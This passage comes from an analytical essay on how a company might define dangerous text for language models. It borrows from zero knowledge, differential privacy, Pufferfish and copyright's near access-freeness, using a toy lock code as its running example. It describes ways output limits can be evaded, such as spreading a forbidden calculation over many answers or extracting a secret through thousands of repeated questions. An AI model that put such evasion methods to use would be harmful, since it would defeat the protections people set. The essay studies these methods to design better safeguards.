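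The definition of zero knowledge does not count the truth of the theorem as added information. This exemption is fine for proofs, but a definition of forbidden text should not automatically copy it, because the fact that a dangerous method works may be the very information a reader lacks.

A verifier who has several conversations brings notes from the first to the second. *CS 594* (Block, 2026), a set of lecture slides on cryptography, explains how *auxiliary-input zero knowledge* deals with this. The verifier may bring any notes z, and the simulator gets the same notes and must succeed whatever they contain. One can then simulate a series of conversations by running the simulators in turn and adding each finished transcript to the notes for the next.

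These notes are auxiliary information, and they serve as the baseline. Cryptographers avoid choosing a baseline by requiring the simulator to succeed for every possible set of notes. Useful text cannot meet that standard, because a reader without the leaflet could not have written even output A. A company would have to set z to, say, the contents of a good library, and then keep adding its own earlier outputs. It would need to include those outputs because a new one can add much more once the reader has an earlier one, as with the two sentences about 64 kinds of object.

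### Counting knowledge in bits

Most useful outputs are not zero-knowledge, so a company would want to measure how much knowledge they give the reader. Goldreich and Petrank compare several ways to do this. Their *fraction* measure allows the simulator to fail. If the best simulator succeeds in a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its runs, and the successful runs taken together look like the real conversation, the conversation carries k bits of knowledge.

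Suppose public material leaves eight possible codes for a lock, and a model prints the right one. A simulator with the same material prints one of the eight at random. It is right with probability 1/8, or 2⁻³, so the model's output carries 3 bits. This assumes that the simulator cannot test its guesses. If trying eight codes on the lock counts as ordinary effort, the simulator can try codes until the lock opens and always print the right one, so the output carries 0 bits. Testing becomes impractical as the number of bits, k, grows. Block points out that a simulator that must guess k bits at once needs 2ᵏ attempts on average, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

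The number of bits also limits what a reader can do with the output. Suppose an output carries k bits and a reader who has it succeeds at some task with probability p. Without the output, the reader could run the simulator, treat the result as real, and still succeed with probability at least p/2ᵏ. So k bits can multiply the chance of success by at most 2ᵏ. The same bound holds for every feasible task, so nobody has to name a target capability. But a limit on bits can be far too strict, because ten obscure facts about medieval trade might carry a great many bits without giving the reader any dangerous capability.

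Goldwasser and colleagues had originally measured knowledge by how easily one could tell simulated conversations from real ones. Goldreich and Petrank object that this undercounts a sender who reveals everything half the time. Suppose a model prints the code of the second lock in half of its answers and refuses in the other half. A simulator that always refuses matches half of this behaviour, so on the original measure the model gives away at most 1 bit. On the fraction measure the simulator also has to guess the code, and the figure is 8.97 bits for a reader who has only an afternoon and cannot test guesses. (Very rare disclosures still slip through. If the model printed the code one time in a million, the fraction measure would give about 0.001 bits.)

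Goldreich and Petrank's *oracle* measure counts the yes/no questions the simulator asks a helper. They prove that it agrees with the fraction measure to within a few bits. Their *hint* measure instead uses the length of a hint written in advance, and it can be far larger. In one of their examples, Alice sends a single bit, but no hint of manageable length would let the simulator produce it, because a hint cannot depend on what the other side asks.

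This is relevant to chatbots, which can answer the exact question that a reader is stuck on. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes how a small language model can gain substantial knowledge from very few bits by choosing yes/no questions for a large one to answer. Even a limit of 10 bits per conversation allows a reader's chance of success to rise about a thousandfold.

### From proofs to text

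The idea also applies to forbidden text, where an output adds nothing if someone with the baseline and an ordinary amount of effort could have produced it. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a rule for what language models may write, so the figures below are only an illustration. They use the fraction measure and assume the reader cannot test codes on the lock. D is a wrong code picked at random.

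| Output | Bits for a reader with an afternoon | Bits for a reader with a month |
|---|---|---|
| A (repeats the leaflet) | 0 | 0 |
| B (second digit of the first lock) | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| C (correct code of the second lock) | 9.97 | 0 |
| D (wrong code for the second lock) | 0.001 | 0 |

This handles D much better than Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, which gave it an infinite score. Almost any guess is a wrong code, so a reader could easily have produced one without help. But the figure for C still depends entirely on how long the reader is willing to work.

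Cryptography usually counts a computation as feasible if it takes *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that their definitions would work with any time limit and that they chose this one partly for simplicity. Polynomial time doesn't help here because it describes how difficulty grows as locks get longer, so it cannot distinguish an hour from a year for a three-digit lock. The problem with single secrets also returns, because a program that just prints 427 runs very quickly. Finzi and colleagues suspect that much finer time limits matter for machine learning.

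A polynomial number of polynomial-time steps still takes polynomial time, so a series of conversations that are each easy to simulate is also easy to simulate as a whole. Limits measured in hours lack this property. Suppose a company allows any output that a reader could have reproduced in a day. A reader could ask for the first day's portion of the calculation for the second lock, then the second day's, and so on. The company would allow each answer, because someone who had the earlier answers could have produced the next one in a day. After about thirty questions, the reader would have the code and would have saved a month. To prevent this, the company would have to add up the time saved over the whole conversation.

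Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, charges for time instead of setting a cut-off, and cites the simulators of zero knowledge as a model. The aim is almost the reverse of finding forbidden text. Pass wants to know how much a person's prompt contributed to something valuable that a language model produced, such as a proof. The difficulty of producing an artifact z after t steps of thinking is

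> −log₂ (probability of producing z) + log₂ (cost of thinking for t steps)

and the model may stop thinking at whichever t makes this smallest. The value of a prompt is the median difficulty without it minus the median difficulty with it. A prompt worth b bits makes the artifact 2ᵇ times cheaper to produce.

We can reverse this by treating the output as the prompt, the reader as the machine and an open lock as the artifact. Suppose that reading C and dialling the code takes a minute, and so does each guess. Without C, guessing takes about 1,000 minutes, which is less than a month of calculation, so C is worth log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. If the reader has software that does the calculation in an hour, C is worth only log₂ 60 = 5.91 bits. The difference between an hour and a year is 13.1 bits. This seems a better way to treat effort than any fixed limit, and it shows how C loses value as the tools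 in the baseline improve.

Pass tried the measure on twelve school mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, using the first step of the correct solution as the prompt. The prompt was clearly valuable in six of the problems, but in five of those six it made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once. It helped by reducing the amount of reasoning the model needed to reach a good answer. A filter that checks only how an output changes a reader's immediate guess could therefore miss this kind of help.

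The median also does not show how well lucky or gifted readers do. Pass allows other quantiles, and for a dangerous capability the most successful 1% of readers may matter more than the typical one.

The choice of artifact matters just as much. Pass imagines that a model proves a theorem unaided, and someone then appends a long random string to the proof and calls the whole text the artifact. A prompt that dictates the string then gets a very high value, though it contributes nothing to the mathematics. A company that defined its target as a particular set of instructions, word for word, would have the same problem, so it would do better to define the target as the open lock.

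## The database privacy goal that proved impossible

A company that has chosen the open lock as its target must still decide what its readers already know. It could avoid that decision by forbidding any text that helps any reader towards the target, whatever else the reader has. Cryptographers have definitions of secrecy about as strong as this, and ciphers that satisfy them. Statisticians wanted the same protection for the people whose records go into published statistics, but *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) announced a proof that no useful database can provide it.

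### Why ciphers can keep secrets

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines a cipher as having *perfect secrecy* if seeing the encrypted message doesn't change the probabilities an outsider assigns to the possible original messages. The encrypted message then adds nothing to what the outsider already knew about the original.

The one-time pad achieves this. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the lock code 427, and they share a random three-digit key, 385. Alice adds the digits one at a time, drops any tens (4 + 3 = 7, 2 + 8 = 0, 7 + 5 = 2), and sends 702. Bob reverses these steps to recover 427. A burglar who intercepts 702 learns nothing about the code, because exactly one key would have produced 702 from each of the 1,000 possible codes, and all the keys are equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this. But the key must be as long as the message, and Alice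 and Bob can use it only once.

Goldwasser and Micali, two of the inventors of zero knowledge, had earlier worked out a definition for burglars with limited computing power. Their 1982 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, set the goal that an adversary obtain no information about the message. Two years later, their *Probabilistic Encryption* required that whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about the message from the encrypted text be "also efficiently computable without the cyphertext". Cryptographers call this *semantic security*. It sets a limit of zero on uplift and covers partial information too, so the burglar should not even get help in guessing whether the code is odd.

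Both definitions hold no matter what the burglar already believes about the message. They can be this strict because Bob has a key and the burglar does not, so the same text can be useful to Bob without helping the burglar.

### Dalenius's goal

A statistical database, such as a census office's, provides totals and averages computed from people's records. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a privacy standard for such databases. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) summarises the standard as the requirement that access to the database should not enable anyone to learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without access.

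This goal is the uplift definition applied to people. The target capability is knowing something about a particular person, the baseline is everything the reader could learn elsewhere, and the cut-off is zero. The goal is also very close to semantic security, except that it protects a fact about a person instead of a message.

The goal would forbid much ordinary science. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a study that links smoking to cancer. Anyone who reads it and knows that a neighbour smokes can make a better guess about the neighbour's health. By Dalenius's standard, the study has reduced the neighbour's privacy, even if the neighbour took no part in it.

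### Dwork and Naor's theorem

Dwork and Naor explain their result with a parable in which a person's exact height is sensitive and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about Gross's height, and the average alone reveals nothing about it, but together they give it exactly.

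The proof turns this parable into a procedure that works against any useful database. A database is useful if it lets users learn the answers to a list of yes/no questions, and they could not have guessed those answers beforehand. Dwork and Naor call the list of answers the *utility vector*, w. They also suppose that the data contain a sensitive fact, y, which is ℓ bits long and hard to guess. An imagined helper who can see all the data then writes a note for the adversary.

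1. The helper finds the sensitive fact y.
2. The helper works out w and distils it into ℓ bits, called r, that look random to anyone who doesn't know w.
3. The helper flips each bit of y wherever r has a 1, and writes down the result together with instructions for distilling w.
4. The adversary gets w from the database, follows the instructions to obtain r, and flips the bits back to recover y.

This is a one-time pad whose key is the useful information. The note is the auxiliary information. A simulator who has the note but no access to the database sees what look like random bits. The theorem states that

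> Pr[adversary with note and database finds y] − Pr[simulator with note alone finds y] ≥ Δ

and, when the adversary learns all of w, Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ). Here γ is the chance that the data contain no sensitive fact of the right length, μ is an upper limit on the chance of finding one from the database without a note, and η is the amount by which r falls short of perfectly random. If each of these is 1% and y is ten bits long, access to the database raises the adversary's chance of success by at least 97 percentage points.

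The attack still works when the database gives only approximately correct answers. Dwork and Naor prove a second version for this case, in which the note includes an error-correcting code so that the adversary can still recover r. If the helper can find y efficiently, both parties do little more computation than an ordinary user of the database.

Ciphers can meet a standard that databases cannot because, as Dwork and Naor explain, a database's user and its adversary are the same person, with "no decryption key to set them apart". A public chatbot has the same problem, because anyone can pose as a legitimate user.

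### A weather report that opens a lock

The code to a third lock is yesterday's rainfall, in tenths of a millimetre, plus 217. A burglar has found a note that gives this rule. It has been a wet month, and before seeing a weather report the burglar thinks all 500 amounts from 0 to 49.9 mm are equally likely. The report gives 21.0 mm, so the code is 210 + 217 = 427.

| What the reader has | Chance of a correct first guess | Entropy |
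|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| Weather report only | 1/1,000 | 9.97 bits |
| Note only | 1/500 | 8.97 bits |
| Both | 1 | 0 bits |

The weather report adds nothing for a reader without the note and 8.97 bits for a reader with it.

The trick would fail in a dry month. If nine days in ten are dry, a burglar who has only the note can try 217 and will usually be right, so the weather report adds little. The theorem therefore requires the useful answers to have high *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely answer. The min-entropy is 8.97 bits in the wet month and only 0.15 bits in the dry month.

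A company that forbade any text that could help any possible reader open the lock would have to forbid weather reports and nearly everything else worth reading, because a burglar might have a note that hides the code behind any facts he could not have predicted. Zero knowledge was already too strict for useful text. The theorem shows that trying to protect only the lock is also too strict, because the note can connect any useful text to the lock.

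Dwork and Naor show only that one such adversary exists for each database, and they call that adversary "arguably contrived". The helper in the proof must know both the secret and what the database will reveal, so the helper could simply tell the adversary the secret. Most people who read weather reports have no such note. Quist thought that one of the pieces of an assembled secret must itself deserve secrecy, and would presumably have blamed the note, since it is the only piece about the lock. In a wet month, however, the note supplies only 1 of the 9.97 bits.

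Two papers question how much the theorem rules out. In *Inferential or Differential*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) object that the theorem's adversary is a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and that a human adversary may behave differently. They conclude that the theorem's practical implication is unclear. Their objection is fair for the general proof, but a human can certainly do arithmetic as simple as adding 217 to a number. *Achieving Dalenius' Goal of Data Privacy with Practical Assumptions* (2017) argues that Dwork mainly showed a leakage of exactly zero to be impractical, which leaves room for a small leakage. But because the gap in the theorem is close to 1, even a small leakage is unachievable if there is no limit on what the adversary may know. The 2017 proposal therefore assumes that every adversary has at least a certain amount of uncertainty. The goal may well be achievable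 under that assumption, but making it requires someone to decide what readers know.

### Differential privacy: what one record adds

Terry Gross's height comes out whether or not Gross is in the database, so Gross could not have prevented it by refusing to take part. Dwork and Frank McSherry responded by changing the baseline. They gave up comparing a reader who sees the output with a reader who does not, and compared an output computed with a person's record with an output computed without it. A randomised procedure K has *ε-differential privacy* if

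> Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one record, and every set S of possible outputs. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the output and would refuse to cover Gross with a probability of 10% if Gross had stayed out of the database. Taking part can raise that probability to 11.05% at most.

Random noise makes this possible. Suppose a survey asks people who own safes whether they use their birthday as the code. Each owner secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the owner tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Owners who use their birthday therefore say yes with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4. Changing one owner's true answer changes the probability of any reply by at most a factor of 3. This gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in the version of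 the definition where the two data sets differ in the content of one record. The survey can still estimate how many owners use their birthday, which is about 30% if 40% of the replies are yes.

The guarantee also extends to combined outputs. If one output has ε = 0.1 and another has ε = 0.2, the two together have an ε of at most 0.3, whatever else a reader knows.

But burglars can also learn from the survey to try birthdays first, including on people who never took part. Under differential privacy, this is not a failure. Bassily and colleagues defend that choice for privacy, arguing that many studies aim to learn general facts about a population, and that it is odd to say a study violated someone's privacy if it would have had the same effect without them. Dangerous knowledge, however, is usually general. How to pick a lock, for example, is a fact about locks that no single person's record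 contains. A company that borrowed this definition would allow the kind of information it wanted to stop.

*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), a more recent proposal, has a similar problem. It protects high-entropy features of the data, such as details peculiar to one record, and allows the disclosure of low-entropy features. This is a sensible way to separate a patient's history from a medical finding. But whether a dangerous method works at all is a yes/no question, so the answer has at most 1 bit of entropy, and it may help an attacker more than pages of detail.

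### Facts that appear in many documents

For a language model, the database is the training text and a record is a passage. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model that researchers at Google trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), plus a tiny allowance for failure. The researchers prompted the model with 50-token extracts from about a million training samples and detected no case in which it continued with the original text.

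This protection would suit a secret that appears only once. Suppose one passage in the training text contains the code of the first lock, and a model trained without it would print that code one time in 1,000. With the passage, the probability is at most e² × 1/1,000, or about 0.7%. A group of c records gets a weaker guarantee, with e^(cε) in place of e^ε. If five passages contain the code, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated passages as separate records, and its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

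Dangerous facts about chemistry or computer security may appear in hundreds of documents, many of which draw on one another. Differential privacy is weak when records are related in this way, even if the secret belongs to one person. *Achieving Dalenius' Goal* calculates that with n records, the most an output could disclose about one individual is nε, not ε. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infectious disease, where deleting one patient's record does little to hide the illness if the records of infected relatives remain. A safe baseline might require deleting everyone's records, but an output that had to closely resemble one computed from an empty database would be useless.

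Models can learn much less than the formal bound allows. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, making 15 passes through the data and varying how often each fact appeared. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even after 900 repetitions, although an ε of 13 allows a single record to change the probability of an output by a factor of over 400,000. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency.

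Still, this kind of training suppresses facts because they are rare, and rare facts are not necessarily dangerous. A model might still learn the published rule for the second lock, if it appears in every locksmith's manual, but would lose thousands of harmless facts that few people have written about. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, against 40% for a comparable model trained without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues also found that such models often make up an answer when they have failed to learn one. In articles about AI topics, an automatic checker judged 38% of the claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new text) and 32% with ε = 8. Wrong answers would frustrate some burglars, as output D does, but they would also mislead everyone else.

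### Listing secrets and attackers in advance

Bounding what one record adds requires no assumptions about the reader, but it protects the wrong thing. The alternative is to keep Dalenius's comparison and make assumptions about the reader. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in 2011 that some assumption is unavoidable, a result known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

Suppose a hospital wants to hide whether Bob is in its data from attackers with any beliefs. One possible attacker is sure that either Bob is in the data and there are no cancer patients, or Bob is absent and there are 10,000. Even a rough count of cancer patients would reveal to this attacker whether Bob is in the data. A similar attacker is possible for every pair of databases that differ about Bob, and the hospital wants to protect everyone else too. The probability of each output must therefore be nearly the same,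 within a factor of e^ε, for any two databases, so the hospital can't publish anything useful.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, published in 2014, turned this into a method. An expert in the subject has to write three lists:

- the potential secrets, which are statements such as "Bob has cancer";
- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart;
- the beliefs that attackers might hold, each expressed as a probability distribution, θ, over the possible data.

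An output satisfies the definition if, for every listed pair s₁ and s₂ and every listed θ that gives both a probability above zero,

> P(output | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(output | s₂, θ)

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ swapped. This limits how far the output can shift an attacker's odds. An attacker who thought s₁ was three times as likely as s₂ will afterwards think it at most 3e^ε times as likely, and at least 3e^−ε times.

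The pairs allow fine distinctions. A hospital could include the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but leave out "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". Readers may then learn that Bob is ill but not which of the two diseases he has.

For the first lock, the secrets are the 1,000 codes, and the company might list every pair of them. Output A, which repeats the first digit given in the leaflet, passes with ε = 0 if every listed attacker has the leaflet. It fails for every ε if any listed attacker lacks the leaflet, because that attacker can now rule out 900 codes. The company could instead drop the pairs of codes that start with different digits, which would declare the first digit public for everyone. Output B, the second digit, fails under all these choices. For the third lock, the weather report passes unless the company lists an attacker who has the note. This seems the right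 way to deal with Dwork and Naor's contrived adversary, because the company must say openly whether it considers such a reader plausible.

Pufferfish also counts general facts that an attacker learns from an output, as a definition of forbidden text must. Bassily and colleagues criticise it because it would count the link between smoking and cancer as a violation of every smoker's privacy. This happens because Pufferfish compares an attacker's beliefs before and after the output, whereas differential privacy compares outputs with and without a record. This may well be a fault in a definition of privacy, but a company that wants to stop readers from learning how to open a lock needs the before-and-after comparison. Later bounds on what language models leak build on that comparison. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish in which attackers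 believe that every record is independent of the others, which would be an absurd belief about documents that copy one another.

The lists are hard to write, and Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that a definition can be bad if it includes only one attacker or leaves out some reasonable ones. A hospital knows roughly what its records contain and who might want them, but a company with a public chatbot has to imagine the beliefs of a great many strangers. The definition gives no protection against a danger that nobody thought to list.

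Even good lists do not guarantee safety once a reader combines outputs. Bai and colleagues construct cases in which either of two outputs leaks nothing by Pufferfish's measure on its own, but together they reveal everything. One case is equivalent to three switches, each equally likely to be up or down, with each switch's position a listed secret. One output shows whether switch 2 matches switch 1 and whether switch 3 does. The other shows whether the number of switches that are up is odd or even. After either output alone, each switch is still equally likely to be up or down, so ε = 0. If the first output shows that both match, the switches must be all up or all down. Three is odd and zero is even, so the second output then reveals every switch's position.

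The problem comes partly from the choice of secrets. The first output rules out six of the eight possible settings, so a company that had listed whole settings instead of single switches would have caught it. But Bai and colleagues give another example in which adding more attackers does not help unless the list includes unrealistic ones. They prove that a mechanism must also satisfy conditions like those of differential privacy if its values of ε are to add up safely over several outputs and stay valid when a reader processes the outputs further. In the lock example, a model would have to be nearly as likely to give any particular answer whether the code was 427 or 428.

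## Copyright: comparing a model with one that never saw the work

Under Pufferfish, a company has to imagine what every reader believes. Copyright researchers avoid this by comparing the company's model with a second model trained without the text in question. If the company's model is hardly more likely than the second to produce a given output, seeing the text has made little difference to what it writes. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) formalized this comparison as *near access-freeness* in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*.

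The name comes from American law. Someone who sues for copyright infringement has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Similarity alone isn't enough, because if two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, each of them owns a copyright. The second model, called the *safe model*, stands in for a poet who never read the original.

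### A limit of k bits

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and safe_C for a model trained without access to the protected work C. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

> Δ_max( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k

Here Δ_max is the *maximum divergence*, the largest value that log₂ [p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)] takes for any output y the model can give. Relative entropy averages the same logarithm, so it can be low even when one output has a very high value, whereas the maximum is always at least as high as that value.

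A limit on the chance of copying follows in two steps. By the definition, p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x) for every single output. Now let E be any set of outputs, such as all the texts that are substantially similar to C, and add up the inequality over the outputs in E:

> p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E|x)

This is the *event bound*. For the first lock, let C be a document that states the code, and suppose the safe model has seen the leaflet but nothing else about the lock. It names the right code with probability 1/100. If k = 3.32, then 2^k is 10, and the company's model may name the code with probability 1/10 at most. If k = 6.64, the bound reaches 1 and limits nothing. (Vyas and colleagues also allow relative entropy as the measure. A limit of 3.32 bits would then let the model print the code about 64% of the time, because all the outputs it has become less likely to give bring the average down.)

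So the bound is only useful when the safe model is very unlikely to produce the protected text. That is a reasonable assumption for a page of a novel, since a model that had never seen the page would have to guess every word by luck. In one experiment with small images, Vyas and colleagues estimated that a safe model would produce a given image with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even with a threshold of 500 bits, the bound stays below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. Copyright never has to protect anything as short as a lock code, because the US Copyright Office treats names and slogans as too short to qualify, but a dangerous fact can easily be that short.

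### Where the safe model comes from

The most direct method is *leave-one-out*, which means deleting every training item that gives access to C, training again from the beginning, and using the resulting model as safe_C. This requires a separate model for each protected work, which is infeasible for a training set that contains millions of them.

Vyas and colleagues found a much cheaper way. They split the training data into two halves and train one model on each, q₁ and q₂. If every protected work appears in only one item, then one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model for that work. They then combine the two:

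> p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a text appeared in only one half of the data, the model trained on the other half would almost never produce it, so taking the minimum suppresses it. If each model prints its own protected work half the time and the two agree about everything else, the combined model prints neither work. For each prompt, k is at most −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs (0 if they are identical, 1 if they have no output in common). If a work can appear in m items, the data must be split into m + 1 parts so that at least one part is free of it.

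They tried a related method on a set of small images to which they had added many copies of two pictures. A model trained on the whole set reproduced both. They then rejected any output that was over 500 bits more likely under this model than under one of the half-models. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 they then generated was a copy.

A safe model can also be trained on data that is older than C or suitably licensed. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The main model is Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model that may have memorised copyrighted books. At each token, the method mixes the two models' probabilities so that the relative entropy stays within a budget, and it carries any unused budget forward. On extracts from 16 novels, across several pairs of models,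 this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the main model and the safe one. With the Llama pair, generation took only about 1.1 times as long.

He et al. suggest using the method wherever a capable model must stay close to a "trusted reference distribution". It would protect lock codes poorly. If the budget is 0.1 bits per token, a hundred tokens of small talk on which the two models agree leave 10 bits unused, enough for the main model to output a code that the safe model would guess one time in 1,000. The allowance works for novels because copying a long passage takes far more bits than small talk can leave unused.

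### Copying in spite of the guarantee

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still let people copy training text word for word.

One theorem is about the minimum rule. Cohen imagines a training method that files every work under a description of its ideas and returns the work whenever a prompt matches that description. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so the prompt contains nothing protected. For instance, a request for rhyming advice on getting through life might return all of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* If no other work in the data has the same ideas, the combined model returns the protected text with probability 1.

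In the lock example, suppose q₁ has the code on file and always prints 427, while q₂ has only the leaflet and gives each of its 100 codes a probability of 1/100. The minimum of the two is 1/100 for 427 and zero for everything else. Rescaling turns that 1/100 into 1, so the combined model always prints 427. The event bound still holds, because the total variation distance for this prompt is 0.99 and k is therefore 6.64, which is just large enough to allow a rise from 1/100 to 1. The weakness is that the minimum rule lets k vary from prompt to prompt.

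Another of Cohen's theorems shows that fixing k in advance doesn't solve the problem. For any k above zero, there is a model that stays within k bits of pure coin-tossing on every prompt, yet lets a user who asks many times recover the whole training set with a probability above 99%. With k = 0.1, the model can answer a question about one binary digit of the code correctly 53.6% of the time, and the majority of 2,000 answers is almost certainly right. Ten binary digits are enough for a three-digit code, so a user can recover it with 20,000 questions.

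Both proofs use models designed to misbehave, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an ordinary image generator, in which repeating a prompt raised the chance of copying a target picture from 0.40% to 13.64%. With prompts written by an algorithm, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Their implementation of the protection differed from the original, so Cohen treats the results as strong evidence but not proof.

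The definition also covers only a model's outputs, so a model could satisfy it even if its weights contained the entire training set. Vyas and colleagues accept this because they only want to prevent copying in outputs, but it would be a serious gap if the model contained a dangerous secret and anyone could download it and inspect its weights.

### The same user in a clean room

Cohen's replacement covers everything a user does with a model, including asking 20,000 questions. It takes its name from *clean-room design*, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. Cohen compares the same user, with the same notes, in two situations. In one, the user has the real model. In the other, the "clean room", the user has a model trained on the same data minus everything that derives from the protected work. There are two parameters:

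- β limits the probability that the user ends up copying in the clean room;
- κ limits the probability that the user ends up copying with the real model.

Cohen calls users who meet the first limit blameless, since they would hardly ever have copied without the model's help. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every blameless user also meets the second limit.

Cohen proved that differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training item, is enough to guarantee this if the data are *golden*, meaning that at most one item derives from any given protected work. If the data give access to N protected works, the guarantee holds with

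> κ = (e^ε N + 1) β + N δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Take ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0. Someone writing a wedding toast, who can live with a 10% risk of copying, needs a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen's own figure for this case is one in a million, which doesn't fit the formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user can achieve one in a million or perhaps one in a billion, so a guarantee for this many works is barely usable. Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, either. Cohen thinks that golden data sets of tens of thousands of items are feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless".

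Still, of all the ideas in the copyright work, this is the closest to uplift, because it compares one person's results with and without the model's special knowledge. To use it for uplift, a company would need to fix the user's notes at its chosen baseline. Cohen's blameless users avoid copying whatever their notes contain, but a burglar whose notes contain the code will open the lock even in the clean room. Fixing the notes works because the inequality behind the theorem also holds for each set of notes separately. If one training item contains the code and ε = 2, a burglar who would succeed 1% of the time in the clean room can succeed at most 7.4% of the time with the real model, however many questions they ask.

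### "I could have copied it from somewhere else"

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) objects that near access-freeness misunderstands the law. Suppose a model prints a poem from its training data, and the model's owner shows that a safe model would have been about as likely to print it. One possible reason is that the safe model's data still contained an imitation of the poem. Under copyright law, it is no defense that the copier would otherwise have copied the work from another source. The paper adapts an example by the judge Learned Hand, in which someone who copied Shmeats's Ode can't excuse it by saying that they would have copied Keats's Ode instead.

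Cohen agrees that the defence would fail in court. Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, adds that the guarantee concerns how often a model will copy in future, but a court is judging one particular output and can compare it with the original.

This objection does not apply to dangerous information. A copyright case depends on where a text came from, so it is a bad defence to say that the reader could have got it elsewhere. Uplift depends on what the reader could have done without the text, so the same defence is a good one if the reader could have found and used the other source in time.

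Independent creation is a complete defence in copyright, but it does not help the owner of the second lock. A model that works out the code from the manufacturer's published rule has copied nothing, and a safe model may be able to do the same calculation. The table gives the smallest k that would permit each of the four outputs. It assumes that the company's model always gives the output when asked, and that the safe model has seen the leaflet and the published rule but no document that states a code.

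| Output | Smallest k if the safe model can't do the calculation | Smallest k if it can |
|---|---|---|
| A (repeats the leaflet) | 0 | 0 |
| B (second digit of the first lock) | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| C (correct code of the second lock) | 9.97 | 0 |
| D (one particular wrong code for the second lock) | 9.97 | infinite |

A more capable safe model makes the rule looser about the correct code and stricter about the wrong one, which is the opposite of what the lock's owner wants. This problem arises because near access-freeness compares two models, and a burglar with one free afternoon may be much less capable than either.

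### Expression is protected and ideas are free

The US Copyright Act does not protect any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". Cohen gives the example of a cookbook, where copyright can protect the text and pictures but not the way to cook a dish. The harm in dangerous text comes from the method it describes, so rewording the text does not make it less harmful.

The event bound still applies, because it holds for any set of outputs, so E could be every text that conveys the method, in whatever words. But then the safe model must have learned nothing about the method from any source, which is much harder to arrange than removing one document. Splitting the data in half no longer works, because if 300 documents describe the method, both halves will almost certainly contain it, both models will learn it, and taking the minimum will preserve it. Guaranteeing that one part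 contains none of them could take 301 parts.

Copyright has a milder version of the same problem. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that removing a work properly means also removing all its duplicates and every similar work. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of music, where plaintiffs usually prove access to a composition by proving access to a recording of it.

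### Models trained on filtered data

So building a safe model for a dangerous method requires filtering a whole training set by subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of the removed knowledge, in which they rated each possible answer separately. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

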